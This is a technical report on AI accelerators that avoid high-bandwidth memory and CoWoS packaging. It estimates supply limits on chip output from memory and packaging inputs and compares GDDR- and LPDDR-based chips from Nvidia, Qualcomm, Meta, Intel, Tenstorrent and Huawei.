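# AI accelerators that use neither high-bandwidth memory nor CoWoS packaging, and how much AI compute they supply

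## How memory and packaging limit AI chip output, and which chips escape the limit

An AI accelerator is a chip built or sold mainly to run the matrix arithmetic of AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Manufacturers rarely disclose how many they make, so analysts often estimate output from the supply of two scarce inputs that nearly all leading chips need. One is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The other is CoWoS, a packaging process run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also fabricates most AI processors. The supply of each input limits how many chips that need it can be made.

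A memory and packaging limit is an upper estimate of AI chip output based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging. It does not include accelerators that use neither, which this report calls HBM-free chips. These are Nvidia's L40S and RTX PRO cards, inference chips that use the low-power memory found in phones and laptops, and processors from Groq and Cerebras that keep the model in memory on the processor itself. How far the estimate falls short depends on the outside share, the fraction of world AI compute that HBM-free chips supply. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e is its peak dense 8-bit operations per second divided by those of one H100, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022.

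An upper limit on how many AI chips the world could have made helps in checking claims about how many exist. Under an international agreement on AI compute, for example, inspectors could compare the total stock that countries declare with this limit.

### The parts of an accelerator

The logic die is the silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC prints these dies on logic wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across, and cuts each disc into dozens of dies. Memory holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its working data. The package holds the silicon, wires its pieces together and connects them to a circuit board. The teardown in TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) shows that the B200, one of the leading chips, uses a variant of CoWoS to join eight HBM stacks and two GPU dies, each close to the largest size that lithography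 machines can print.

HBM is a stack of eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers, with a very wide connection to the processor. A stack of the HBM3E generation needs more than a thousand wires (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*), and neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package base can carry wires that dense. CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) carries them in a shared layer of fine wiring underneath the logic dies and the stacks. A designer who chooses HBM therefore needs CoWoS, or something very like it, so the two shortages usually affect the same chips.

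The other three kinds of memory need no such layer. GDDR is graphics DRAM, which board makers solder around the processor. LPDDR is low-power DRAM for phones and laptops, and it is cheap per gigabyte but slower than HBM. SRAM is made of transistors on the logic die, so data travels very little, but each gigabyte takes up a lot of expensive silicon. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second a chip can read from its memory, matters most when comparing them.

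| Memory | Location | Typical bandwidth | Typical capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | In stacks beside the logic die, inside the package | 2–8 TB/s | 80–288 GB |
| GDDR | On the circuit board around the processor | 0.3–1.8 TB/s | 24–96 GB |
| LPDDR | On the board or package, close to the processor | roughly 0.1–0.5 TB/s | tens to hundreds of GB |
| SRAM | On the logic die | 80 TB/s (Groq's first LPU) to 21,000 TB/s (Cerebras WSE-3) | 0.23 GB to 44 GB |

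The HBM figures come from *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), a paper on running models across mixed hardware, except for the top capacity, which is raised to match Nvidia's newer B300. The other rows use rounded figures from manufacturers' specifications. The two SRAM entries differ so much because Groq's processor is a single die and Cerebras's is an entire wafer.

Off-chip memory of every kind connects along the edges of the logic die, which *MemExplorer* (2026), a study of memory choices for inference chips, calls the die's shoreline. This edge is limited, and HBM moves far more data across each stretch of it than other memory does. Buyers pay more for this bandwidth. *HBM Is Not All You Need* puts HBM3E at roughly $15 per gigabyte, about three times the price of commodity GDDR. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), HBM's price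 per gigabyte has risen over time, while that of standard DRAM fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025, before all memory prices jumped in 2026.

### Why language models need fast memory

Inference means running a trained model, and its first of two stages, prefill, processes the prompt. The chip works on all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory in many calculations. Arithmetic speed is therefore the main limit. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses the standard roofline model, which caps a chip's speed at the smaller of its peak arithmetic rate and B × I, where B is memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations per byte read. Prefill has a high I, so a chip with modest bandwidth can still run it near full speed.

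Decode, the second stage, produces the answer one token at a time. The chip has to read all the weights again for every token, and for a single user it uses each weight only once per reading, so I is low and memory bandwidth limits the speed. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 GB. Reading it takes 17.5 milliseconds at 8 TB/s and 140 milliseconds at 1 TB/s, and faster arithmetic doesn't reduce that time. Operators lessen the problem by batching, which means generating tokens for many users at once so that the whole batch shares each pass over the weights.

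Batching runs into the KV cache. While a model generates text it keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token in the context, because each new token has to be compared with all the earlier ones. At 16-bit precision Patel and Singh give the cache's size in bytes, for one user, as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2

The first 2 is for keys and values, and the last 2 is for the two bytes each number takes. LLaMA-3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, which comes to about 328 kilobytes per token, or 43 GB for a context of 128,000 tokens. The older LLaMA-2 7B stores more per token, and at that length (far beyond what the model supports) its cache would fill 69 GB, five times the size of its weights. Each user in a batch has a separate cache, and the chip must read all of them at every step, so decode needs capacity as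 well as bandwidth. For this reason, *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, puts HBM on the decode chip and rules out SRAM as too costly for the capacity required.

Giving the two stages to different kinds of chips is called disaggregated serving. In some versions, the operator splits the decode stage and sends only parts of it to another chip. A chip that is a poor choice for the whole job may still suit part of it, which is one reason HBM-free chips have a market in large data centres.

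### The limit as a formula

A factory can make no more chips than its scarcest input allows:

maximum chips = the smallest, over all inputs, of (supply × yield ÷ amount used per chip)

Yield is the fraction of the input that ends up in working chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI, has published most of the numbers needed to do this calculation for the B200, a Blackwell GPU. Suppose the world's entire 2025 supply had gone into the B200.

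A B200 has two logic dies of about 800 mm² each and 192 GB of HBM3E, which costs $2,880 at Epoch AI's central price of $15 per gigabyte. Roughly 62 dies of that size fit on a wafer, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that 60% of them work. For packaging yield, Epoch AI uses a range of 65% to 95%, with a midpoint of 80%. This yield applies to every input because a package that fails its test must be scrapped along with its dies and memory. Morgan Stanley estimates that a CoWoS wafer holds 14 packages, as reported by de Vries-Gao (2025) in *Artificial intelligence*.

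| Input | World supply in 2025 | Used per B200 | Yield | Most B200s possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $35 billion | $2,880 | 80% | 9.7 million |
| CoWoS wafers | about 640,000 | 1/14 of a wafer | 80% | 7.2 million |
| Logic wafers (5 nm class) | about 2.4 million | 2/62 of a wafer | 60% × 80% | 36 million |

CoWoS has the smallest figure, so it sets the limit for the B200. The B300's larger memory, 288 GB per chip, would make HBM the limit instead. Assuming the same price per gigabyte and number of packages per wafer, there would be enough HBM for only 6.5 million B300s.

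These totals are rough. A packaging yield of 65% would lower the CoWoS ceiling to 5.8 million, and 95% would raise it to 8.5 million. Neither would change the order of the three inputs, because yield multiplies all of them. The packages-per-wafer figure is less certain. De Vries-Gao assumed only seven finished Blackwell chips per wafer for 2024, when Nvidia was struggling with the new process, and using that figure would lower the ceiling to 4.5 million.

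A chip that uses neither HBM nor CoWoS isn't limited by a shortage of either. Its output depends instead on the supply of logic wafers, boards, ordinary packaging and whatever memory it uses. An SRAM-only chip needs no separate memory supply, because its memory is part of the logic die. In the table, logic wafers allow five times as many chips as CoWoS does, though makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment were using most of those wafers.

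The memory terms in the formula partly depend on each other, because manufacturers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, mainly by adding tools that drill and fill vertical connections through the silicon. HBM also needs more wafer area per bit. Patel and colleagues give SK Hynix's HBM3 a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, against 0.296 for its DDR4. A boom in HBM can therefore reduce the supply of GDDR and LPDDR.

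### How much of each input the large designers use

The formula gives an upper limit, and comparing that limit with actual use requires chip counts. The most complete public attempt at these counts is the dataset that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) announced in May. It covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still gave the same period in late November 2026, so the dataset does not cover the current year. The documentation lists several uses for the data, including assessing whether sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.

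Epoch AI starts from its separate sales dataset, which infers chip numbers largely from company revenue and leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras. It then shifts each sale back to when the factory used the input, about ten weeks earlier for logic and eight for HBM and packaging. It also adds the many chips that companies had made but not sold. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down stock that Epoch AI estimates at 600,000 to 700,000 chips, and Reuters reported about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of that year.

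The next step turns chips into inputs:

- logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

This calculation reverses the formula for the limit. Epoch AI divides the results by its estimates of world supply, which it makes differently for logic, CoWoS and HBM. For logic, it divides TSMC's reported revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers by an assumed price per wafer, then scales up the result by assuming that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' figures of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. It estimates total HBM supply from the memory makers' revenue and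 market shares, and checks the estimate against Micron's statement that the market was worth about $35 billion in 2025. Because most of these quantities are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the model 10,000 times with different values from the plausible ranges and reports a 90% interval around each estimate.

In 2025 the four designers together used about 90% of the world's HBM by value, about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and about 10% of its advanced logic capacity. Nvidia alone used 69% of the HBM and 58.5% of the CoWoS. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which assumed a longer lag for logic and treated inventories more crudely, put HBM and CoWoS both above 90% and logic at about 12%. Differences of a few points are therefore not very meaningful, but revisions of that size would still leave the four designers using most of the HBM and CoWoS and only a small share of the advanced logic.

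Within those two years the bottleneck moved from CoWoS to HBM, which is consistent with the calculation for the B200 and B300. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded CoWoS capacity quickly, and from the second quarter of 2025 their share stayed between 83% and 86%. Their share of HBM supply rose from roughly two-thirds throughout 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, when the B300 made up most of Nvidia's unit sales. The rise was partly due to American export controls, which cut Chinese buyers off from HBM in December 2024.

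Epoch AI's annual figures agree well with outside estimates. TrendForce, a market research firm, put Nvidia's share of 2025 HBM at 68%, one percentage point below Epoch AI's figure. Not all the checks are independent, though, because the trade site SemiWiki supplied some of the model's CoWoS capacity figures and also some of the estimates used to test it. The quarterly figures are less certain than the annual ones because they depend on guesses about when a given stock of chips was made.

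### Why the leftover supply cannot reveal HBM-free chips

Epoch AI does not track Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Groq, SambaNova, Huawei or Cambricon. Each table in its dataset has a row named "Other", which is the world supply of an input minus what the four designers it tracks used. That row can't isolate the missing chips because it combines demand from other companies with idle capacity, stock that suppliers hold and error.

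The HBM residual sometimes reflects real demand. In the last quarter of 2024 it rose to 36% of supply, about $2.65 billion, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM ahead of the export controls. But cards that use GDDR don't affect the residual, however many are made, because they don't use HBM. Likewise, chips packaged without CoWoS don't affect the CoWoS residual.

Unlike the other residuals, the logic residual could include wafers for HBM-free chips, since they all need logic silicon. But it is about 90% of all advanced wafers and includes the processors in most of the world's phones. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined. A few tens of thousands of wafers for unusual accelerators would be too few to detect in that total, so any count of HBM-free chips has to come from other records.

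Estimates of AI's electricity use based on CoWoS capacity also leave out chips packaged without it, such as those on GDDR cards. In the *Joule* commentary that supplied the packaging figures above, de Vries-Gao estimated this electricity use, which technology companies do not report separately. He took analysts' estimates of CoWoS capacity, about 327,400 wafers in 2024, and multiplied Nvidia's and AMD's shares by the number of chips per wafer. For Nvidia's Hopper chips, at 29 per wafer, this gave 3.3 million units in 2024. He then multiplied by rated power and adjusted for the rest of each server, cooling and partial use. He estimated that systems built in 2023 and 2024 could draw 5.3 to 9.4 gigawatts in 2025. The upper figure assumes that other customers' share of CoWoS goes into chips with similar power needs.

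### Sorting chips by memory and packaging

Two questions are enough to place a chip: does it use HBM, and does it use CoWoS?

| | Uses CoWoS | Does not use CoWoS |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses HBM** | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell, AMD MI300, Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | Huawei Ascend, AMD MI200 |
| **Does not use HBM** | No major AI accelerator | Nvidia L40S and RTX PRO, Qualcomm Cloud AI 100, Groq LPU, Cerebras WSE-3 |

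Only the chips at the bottom right escape both the memory and packaging limits. Those at the top right escape the packaging limit but still need HBM. The important example is Huawei, which builds its Ascend processors through a manufacturing chain separate from TSMC's. These processors were about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. An estimate based on CoWoS alone would miss them, but one based on HBM would count them if it covered the whole world's HBM, including whatever China makes or has stockpiled.

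The bottom left cell, CoWoS without HBM, is empty because a designer who pays for dense wiring in an AI accelerator normally wants it to connect the memory. CoWoS can also join logic dies to one another without HBM, as the chip company Xilinx did for a large programmable chip in the early 2010s.

Some chips with HBM are hard to classify as CoWoS or non-CoWoS. TechSearch International (2025) lists AMD's MI200 as connecting its HBM through an "elevated fanout bridge", a small piece of silicon set into the package, yet de Vries-Gao counts the same chip as a CoWoS product at 16 per wafer. Intel also has its own bridge technology, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes how Intel routes the wiring for HBM4E, a coming generation of memory, through it. The trade publication DIGITIMES counts such "CoWoS-like" capacity together with CoWoS. It forecast a total of 1.313 million wafers for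 2026, with TSMC reaching 88,000 a month by December. Even at 88,000 in every month of the year, TSMC would supply only 1.056 million, so at least about a fifth of the forecast total would have to come from other companies. This matters more for an estimate of chip output than how any one product is classified, because a packaging limit that covers TSMC alone is too low, even for chips with HBM.

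Cerebras raises a different problem of definition. TrendForce (2025) cites a TSMC executive who named Cerebras and Tesla's Dojo project as pursuing wafer-scale integration, and TSMC now offers a wafer-sized packaging process too. Cerebras itself belongs at the bottom right because it leaves its wafer uncut, with the memory already on it, so it has no separate dies for CoWoS to join.

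## Chip designs that use GDDR or LPDDR memory

Copper traces in an ordinary circuit board or package base connect a processor to its GDDR or LPDDR memory. These traces are much wider than the wires in CoWoS's shared layer, so fewer fit around the processor. GDDR makes up for this by sending data very fast along each trace, while LPDDR uses low voltages and modest speeds to save power.

### How GDDR reaches high bandwidth

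The same sum gives the bandwidth of any memory:

bandwidth (GB/s) = bus width (bits) × data rate per pin (Gbps) ÷ 8

Memory bandwidth is the bus width, which is the number of data wires between the processor and its memory, multiplied by the data rate of each wire and divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition, a professional graphics card, uses GDDR7, the newest generation of GDDR. Nvidia's white paper on the RTX PRO Blackwell architecture lists a 512-bit bus and 28 Gbps per pin, and 512 × 28 ÷ 8 comes to 1,792 GB/s. The B300 gets up to 8 TB/s from eight HBM stacks, according to Nvidia's slides for the 2025 Hot Chips conference. Each stack has 1,024 data wires, so the B300 has 8,192 and needs only about 7.8 Gbps from each. The GDDR card has a sixteenth as many wires and runs each one 3.6 times as fast.

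GDDR signals are fast enough to distort as they cross a circuit board, and much of the work on GDDR goes into keeping them readable. GDDR6 sends one bit per signal, as a high or low voltage. GDDR6X, which Nvidia used in some earlier cards, sends two bits per signal by using four voltage levels, but the levels are close together, so noise can turn one into another. GDDR7 uses three levels, a scheme called PAM3. Two PAM3 signals have nine possible combinations, and three bits need only eight, so each signal carries 1.5 bits on average. That is 50% more than GDDR6 at the same signalling rate, and the levels are further apart than in GDDR6X.

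Each GDDR7 chip has 32 data pins. Semiconductor Engineering's *GDDR7 Tackles Massive-Context AI Inference*, an article that promotes Rambus memory controllers, puts the current speed at up to 32 Gbps per pin, or 128 GB/s per chip, with a roadmap to 48 Gbps. Four chips would be enough for a small inference processor that needs 500 GB/s. Large processors are harder to supply, because sixteen chips fill a 512-bit bus and give 2 TB/s at 32 Gbps. Even at 48 Gbps, the same bus would give only 3.1 TB/s, a little less than an H100 had in 2022.

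A wider bus would increase bandwidth, but space on the board and along the processor's edge limits its width. Matching the B300's 8 TB/s at 32 Gbps per pin would take 63 memory chips and a bus of about 2,000 bits. The chips would all have to sit within a few centimetres of the processor, and their connections would need more edge space than a single die has available. Nvidia's current GDDR cards have buses of at most 512 bits.

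Power also limits how much bandwidth a chip can get from GDDR memory. In *Another Giant Leap* (2025), Patel, Nishball and Chen estimate that Rubin CPX, a GDDR7 chip that Nvidia announced in 2025, would draw about 800 W by itself and 880 W with the rest of its module, which includes memory with 2 TB/s of bandwidth. If the memory accounts for most of the extra 80 W, then 8 TB/s would need roughly 300 W for the memory alone.

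The bus also limits capacity. Board makers can attach two memory chips to each 32-bit connection, one on either side of the board, with each chip using half its pins. This layout, called clamshell, doubles the capacity and leaves the bandwidth unchanged. A 512-bit bus has 16 of these connections, so it can support 32 chips, or 96 GB with 3 GB chips. The RTX PRO 6000 has this much memory, a third of what the B300 has.

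### Nvidia's L40S and RTX PRO 6000

Nvidia's GDDR cards for data centres use dies that it designed mainly for graphics. The L40S, from 2023, uses the 608.5 mm² AD102 die, which TSMC makes on the same 4N process as the H100. Supermicro's datasheet *NVIDIA L40S Systems* lists 48 GB of GDDR6 and 864 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which works out to 18 Gbps per pin on the card's 384-bit bus. The card draws up to 350 W.

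The speeds in such datasheets need adjusting before they can be compared. Supermicro lists the L40S at 1,466 teraflops in FP8, an 8-bit number format, but this assumes sparsity, a mode that skips half the multiplications when the model's weights contain zeros in a fixed pattern. The dense rate, without sparsity, is 733 teraflops. The comparison column lists the "H100 NVL" at 7,916 teraflops, which also assumes sparsity and covers a pair of GPUs, so one H100 has a dense rate of 1,979 teraflops. An L40S is therefore worth 0.37 H100e, twice the ratio of the two printed numbers.

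The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition followed in 2025. It combines 96 GB of GDDR7 with the GB202 die, which is 750 mm² and also made on 4N. Nvidia's datasheet lists the card's bandwidth as 1,597 GB/s, so its memory runs at about 25 Gbps per pin, compared with 28 Gbps in the Workstation Edition. Power is adjustable up to 600 W.

The datasheet doesn't list an FP8 (8-bit) speed for the Server Edition, but the Workstation Edition's figures allow an estimate. The white paper lists the Workstation Edition at 1,007.6 dense teraflops in FP8 and 126 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The Server Edition has the same number of cores and reaches 120 teraflops in 32-bit arithmetic, which suggests a clock about 5% slower. Its dense FP8 speed should then be about 960 teraflops, or 0.49 H100e.

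These GDDR cards avoid HBM and CoWoS but use roughly twice the wafer area of an H100 for the same peak speed, on the same manufacturing process. This is partly because their dies also contain hardware for ray tracing, video and display. An H100 die is 814 mm², while the L40S uses about 1,640 mm² of logic silicon per H100e and the RTX PRO 6000 about 1,550 mm².

Neither card has NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, so they communicate through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard slot in servers. The L40S uses PCIe 4.0, which carries about 64 GB/s counting both directions, and the RTX PRO 6000 uses PCIe 5.0, which carries about 128 GB/s. A B300 has 1,800 GB/s over NVLink. The difference matters for any model too large for one card, because cards that share a model must exchange intermediate results many times per token. Ten L40S cards fit in one of Supermicro's larger servers and together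 hold 480 GB of memory, but the links between them are far slower than each card's own memory.

### GeForce cards and Tenstorrent

Nvidia's gaming cards often use the same chips as its professional ones. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, an analysis of the architecture, compares the GeForce RTX 5090 with the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition, which both use the GB202 chip. The two cards have the same 512-bit bus, 28 Gbps memory and 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth. The gaming card has 170 active cores and 96 MB of shared cache, while the professional card has 188 cores and 128 MB. They differ most in memory capacity, with 32 GB on the gaming card and 96 GB on the professional one.

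Nvidia also limits the gaming card's AI arithmetic. It rates the RTX 5090 at 838 dense FP8 teraflops when the chip adds up results in 16-bit precision, and half that in 32-bit precision, which is safer for training. The RTX PRO cards run at full speed in both cases. The Server Edition adds features that cloud companies want. One card can serve as up to four isolated GPUs with 24 GB each, and it supports confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a customer's program runs. It has no fans because the server blows air through it. The licence for Nvidia's GeForce drivers restricts data-centre use, although the hardware would work there.

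GeForce cards are not AI accelerators in this report's sense, since most buyers want them for games. But an RTX 5090, at 0.42 H100e on the more generous FP8 figure, is close to an RTX PRO 6000 in peak speed, so including gaming cards in a count can make a large difference to the total.

Tenstorrent, a North American start-up, uses GDDR6 in chips it designed for AI from the beginning. Its Blackhole p150 card has 32 GB of memory with 512 GB/s of bandwidth, draws up to 300 W and reaches 664 teraflops in the company's own 8-bit format. Tenstorrent built Ethernet connections into the processor, and the card has four 800 Gbps ports, so buyers can connect many cards without sending all the traffic through PCIe. This helps with one weakness of Nvidia's GDDR cards, but the p150 has less memory bandwidth than the L40S.

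### Rubin CPX and its change to HBM

Rubin CPX was the GDDR design with the best chance of taking over a large part of AI computing. Nvidia (2025) announced it in September 2025 as a chip for prefill and expected it to be available at the end of 2026. It was to have a single die, 128 GB of GDDR7 and 30 petaflops in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. Patel and colleagues interpret the 30 petaflops as a figure with sparsity and put the dense rate at 20 petaflops. They describe a die of nearly the largest printable size in a conventional package, without CoWoS or NVLink.

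Patel and colleagues compare Rubin CPX with the R200, the two-die HBM chip of the same generation. The R200 had 33.3 dense petaflops at 4 bits, 288 GB of memory and 20.5 TB/s of bandwidth. Rubin CPX would have supplied 60% of that arithmetic speed with 10% of the bandwidth, and they estimate that its memory would have cost a fifth as much. Earlier GDDR chips were much slower relative to HBM chips. GB202 cards, for example, have only about 20% of the arithmetic speed of a B200.

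Nvidia planned to sell racks with 144 CPX chips and 72 R200 packages. The CPX chips would have supplied 4.3 of each rack's 7.9 exaflops at 4 bits (with sparsity) but only 16% of its memory bandwidth. An estimate based on HBM would have included the R200s but not the CPX chips, leaving out more than half of the rack's peak 4-bit compute. Nvidia did not publish an 8-bit speed for CPX. If that speed had been a third to a half of the 4-bit speed, as in other recent Nvidia chips, each CPX would have counted as about 3 to 5 H100e.

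A second version put the CPX chips in a separate rack. According to Lockwood's technical notes, *Rubin CPX*, the chips would have sent the KV cache from prefill over the data centre's network to an HBM machine for decode.

GDDR7 might not always have kept such a fast processor busy. At 20 petaflops and 2 TB/s, the chip would have to perform 10,000 operations for each byte it reads to run at full speed. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, and each token uses it for one multiplication and one addition, or four operations per byte. The chip would therefore have to process about 2,500 tokens together, compared with about 400 for an R200. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their parts. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts per token, each expert receives one token in 32, and the requirement rises to about 80,000 tokens for CPX and 13,000 for the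 R200. The prompts of up to a million tokens in Nvidia's announcement would have been long enough, but shorter ones would have left much of the processor idle unless the operator combined many of them.

In March 2026 Nvidia withdrew the chip. Ian Buck, the vice-president in charge of Nvidia's data-centre computing, said "we've pulled CPX" in a press session transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026). He said it was still a good idea, but that Nvidia wanted to focus that year on speeding up decode with processors from Groq, and that existing GPUs were sufficient for prefill. PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light of day this year* relays a report from the Korean publication The Elec that the industry regarded the project as effectively cancelled, because there was no sign of orders for circuit boards or GDDR7.

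Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported a different explanation. Its industry sources believed that GDDR7 had proved too slow and too small even for prefill, and that Nvidia would switch to HBM. Zuhair mentions similar reports in *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* and suggests that the idea might return with Feynman, a generation due in 2028.

By September 2026 the reports had changed again. Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* ("with HBM4 instead of GDDR7"), on the German site Hardwareluxx, gives early 2027 as the new date for Rubin CPX. *Nvidia Reportedly Restarts and Redesigns Rubin CPX GPU for AI Prefill* describes a chip with 168 GB of HBM4, compute performance close to that of an ordinary Rubin GPU and a maximum power of 2,300 W. These are press reports about an unreleased product, and the details may be wrong. If Nvidia has switched to HBM4, Rubin CPX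 is no longer an HBM-free chip, and the switch supports the industry sources' view that GDDR7 was part of the problem. The GDDR7 version appears never to have reached the market.

### Why LPDDR gives much capacity and little bandwidth

The same formula applies to LPDDR, but the numbers are smaller. LPDDR5 runs at 6.4 Gbps per pin and LPDDR5X at about 8.5 Gbps. Meta's second AI chip has a 256-bit LPDDR5 bus, so its bandwidth is 256 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 204.8 GB/s, about an eighth of that of the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition.

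LPDDR capacity is easier to increase than bandwidth because memory makers can stack several dies in one package. The dies share the same data wires, so each extra die adds capacity but no bandwidth. Meta's chip has 128 GB on 256 data wires, or half a gigabyte per wire. The RTX PRO 6000 has less than a fifth of a gigabyte per wire, even with clamshell.

Dividing a chip's memory bandwidth by its capacity gives the number of times per second it can read its whole memory. An H100 can do so 42 times, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition 17 times and Meta's chip 1.6 times. If a language model filled the memory and needed all of it for each token, Meta's chip would take more than half a second to generate each token. LPDDR therefore suits small models, models that keep a lot of data in memory but read little of it for each request, and work that doesn't need a fast response.

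LPDDR is also spreading into servers that use HBM. Peddie, in *Micron and Qualcomm chase memory differently*, describes removable LPDDR modules that draw about a third of the power of standard server memory and can hold the parts of a KV cache that a GPU doesn't need immediately. These modules serve as memory for the server's central processor, and the GPU still depends on HBM and CoWoS. LPDDR sales to data centres therefore don't indicate how many accelerators do without HBM.

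### Accelerators with LPDDR

Meta designed its early MTIA chips (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) mostly to recommend posts and advertisements. LPDDR suits recommendation models because they store enormous tables but read only a few rows for each request. The first version, from 2023, was a 7 nm chip that drew 25 W and had 64 GB of LPDDR5 at 176 GB/s. The second, from 2024, is a 5 nm die of about 420 mm² that performs 354 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 0.18 H100e, at 90 W. Meta added 256 MB of SRAM at 2.7 TB/s, so the chip can keep frequently used data on the die and read from LPDDR less often. Later versions, from the MTIA 300 onwards, use HBM, so the memory limit applies to them.

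Qualcomm has used LPDDR for longer. Its Cloud AI 100 Ultra card combines four 7 nm processors with 128 GB of LPDDR4X. The card has a total memory bandwidth of 548 GB/s and performs 870 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.44 H100e, at only 150 W. In October 2025 Qualcomm announced two successors, the AI200 for 2026 and the AI250 for 2027, which it plans to sell in liquid-cooled racks. An AI200 card has 768 GB of LPDDR, more than two and a half times the memory of a B300. The announcement did not include the card's bandwidth or arithmetic speed.

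For the AI250, Qualcomm wants to remove LPDDR's main weakness, its low bandwidth, by shortening the distance that data travels. Peddie describes a logic die stacked directly beneath the LPDDR, with dense vertical connections through the silicon between them. Qualcomm calls this High Bandwidth Compute and claims 133 TB/s of "effective" bandwidth per card and up to six times HBM's bandwidth per watt. An ordinary 64-bit LPDDR5X package supplies about 68 GB/s, so it would take almost 2,000 such packages to reach 133 TB/s. The figure must therefore refer to traffic inside the stacks, and it isn't comparable with the bandwidth that Nvidia quotes for HBM. Qualcomm hopes to commercialise the AI300 in fiscal 2027 and is targeting 54 times the AI200's bandwidth.

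If the stacking works, a chip without HBM could become competitive at decode. But the memory shortage might still partly limit its supply. The vertical connections require the same kind of drilling and filling used to turn ordinary DRAM into HBM, so Qualcomm's suppliers could compete with HBM makers for the same tools.

Intel announced Crescent Island in October 2025 as an air-cooled GPU for inference, with 160 GB of LPDDR5X, and planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026. The announcement did not give the chip's bandwidth, speed, power or packaging. Because Crescent Island uses LPDDR5X, it does not depend on the supply of HBM. It is less certain that it avoids CoWoS, though Intel has its own methods of joining dies and has less reason than most companies to buy TSMC's.

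Huawei's best-known Ascend chips use HBM, but its Atlas 300I Duo inference card doesn't. The card has two smaller processors from the Ascend 310P line and 96 GB of LPDDR4X, with a combined bandwidth of 408 GB/s. It performs 280 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 150 W, equivalent to 0.14 H100e. With twice as much memory as the L40S, one card can hold a fairly large model, though it generates answers slowly. The older, slower LPDDR4X is also much easier for a Chinese company to obtain than HBM.

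### Specifications compared

The table gives peak dense speeds in trillions of 8-bit operations per second, and link speeds count both directions. The Rubin CPX row describes the GDDR7 version from 2025, and Patel and colleagues estimated its power. The H100 and the B300, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, are included for comparison.

| Chip or card | Process and die | Memory | Bandwidth | 8-bit speed | H100e | Power | Links |
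|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L40S | 4N, 608.5 mm² | 48 GB GDDR6 | 864 GB/s | 733 | 0.37 | 350 W | PCIe 4.0, 64 GB/s |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | 4N, 750 mm² | 96 GB GDDR7 | 1,597 GB/s | about 960 | 0.49 | up to 600 W | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX (withdrawn version) | 3 nm, about 800 mm² | 128 GB GDDR7 | about 2,000 GB/s | not published | perhaps 3–5 | about 800 W | PCIe 6.0 |
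| Tenstorrent Blackhole p150 | 6 nm | 32 GB GDDR6 | 512 GB/s | 664 | 0.34 | 300 W | Ethernet, 4 × 800 Gbps each way |
| Meta MTIA, second version | 5 nm, about 420 mm² | 128 GB LPDDR5 | 204.8 GB/s | 354 | 0.18 | 90 W | PCIe 5.0 |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | 7 nm, four dies | 128 GB LPDDR4X | 548 GB/s | 870 | 0.44 | 150 W | PCIe 4.0 |
| Qualcomm AI200 | not published | 768 GB LPDDR | not published | not published | – | not published | PCIe and Ethernet |
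| Intel Crescent Island | not published | 160 GB LPDDR5X | not published | not published | – | not published | not published |
| Huawei Atlas 300I Duo | two Ascend 310P chips | 96 GB LPDDR4X | 408 GB/s | 280 | 0.14 | 150 W | PCIe 4.0 |
| **Nvidia H100** | 4N, 814 mm² | 80 GB HBM3 | 3,350 GB/s | 1,979 | 1 | 700 W | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
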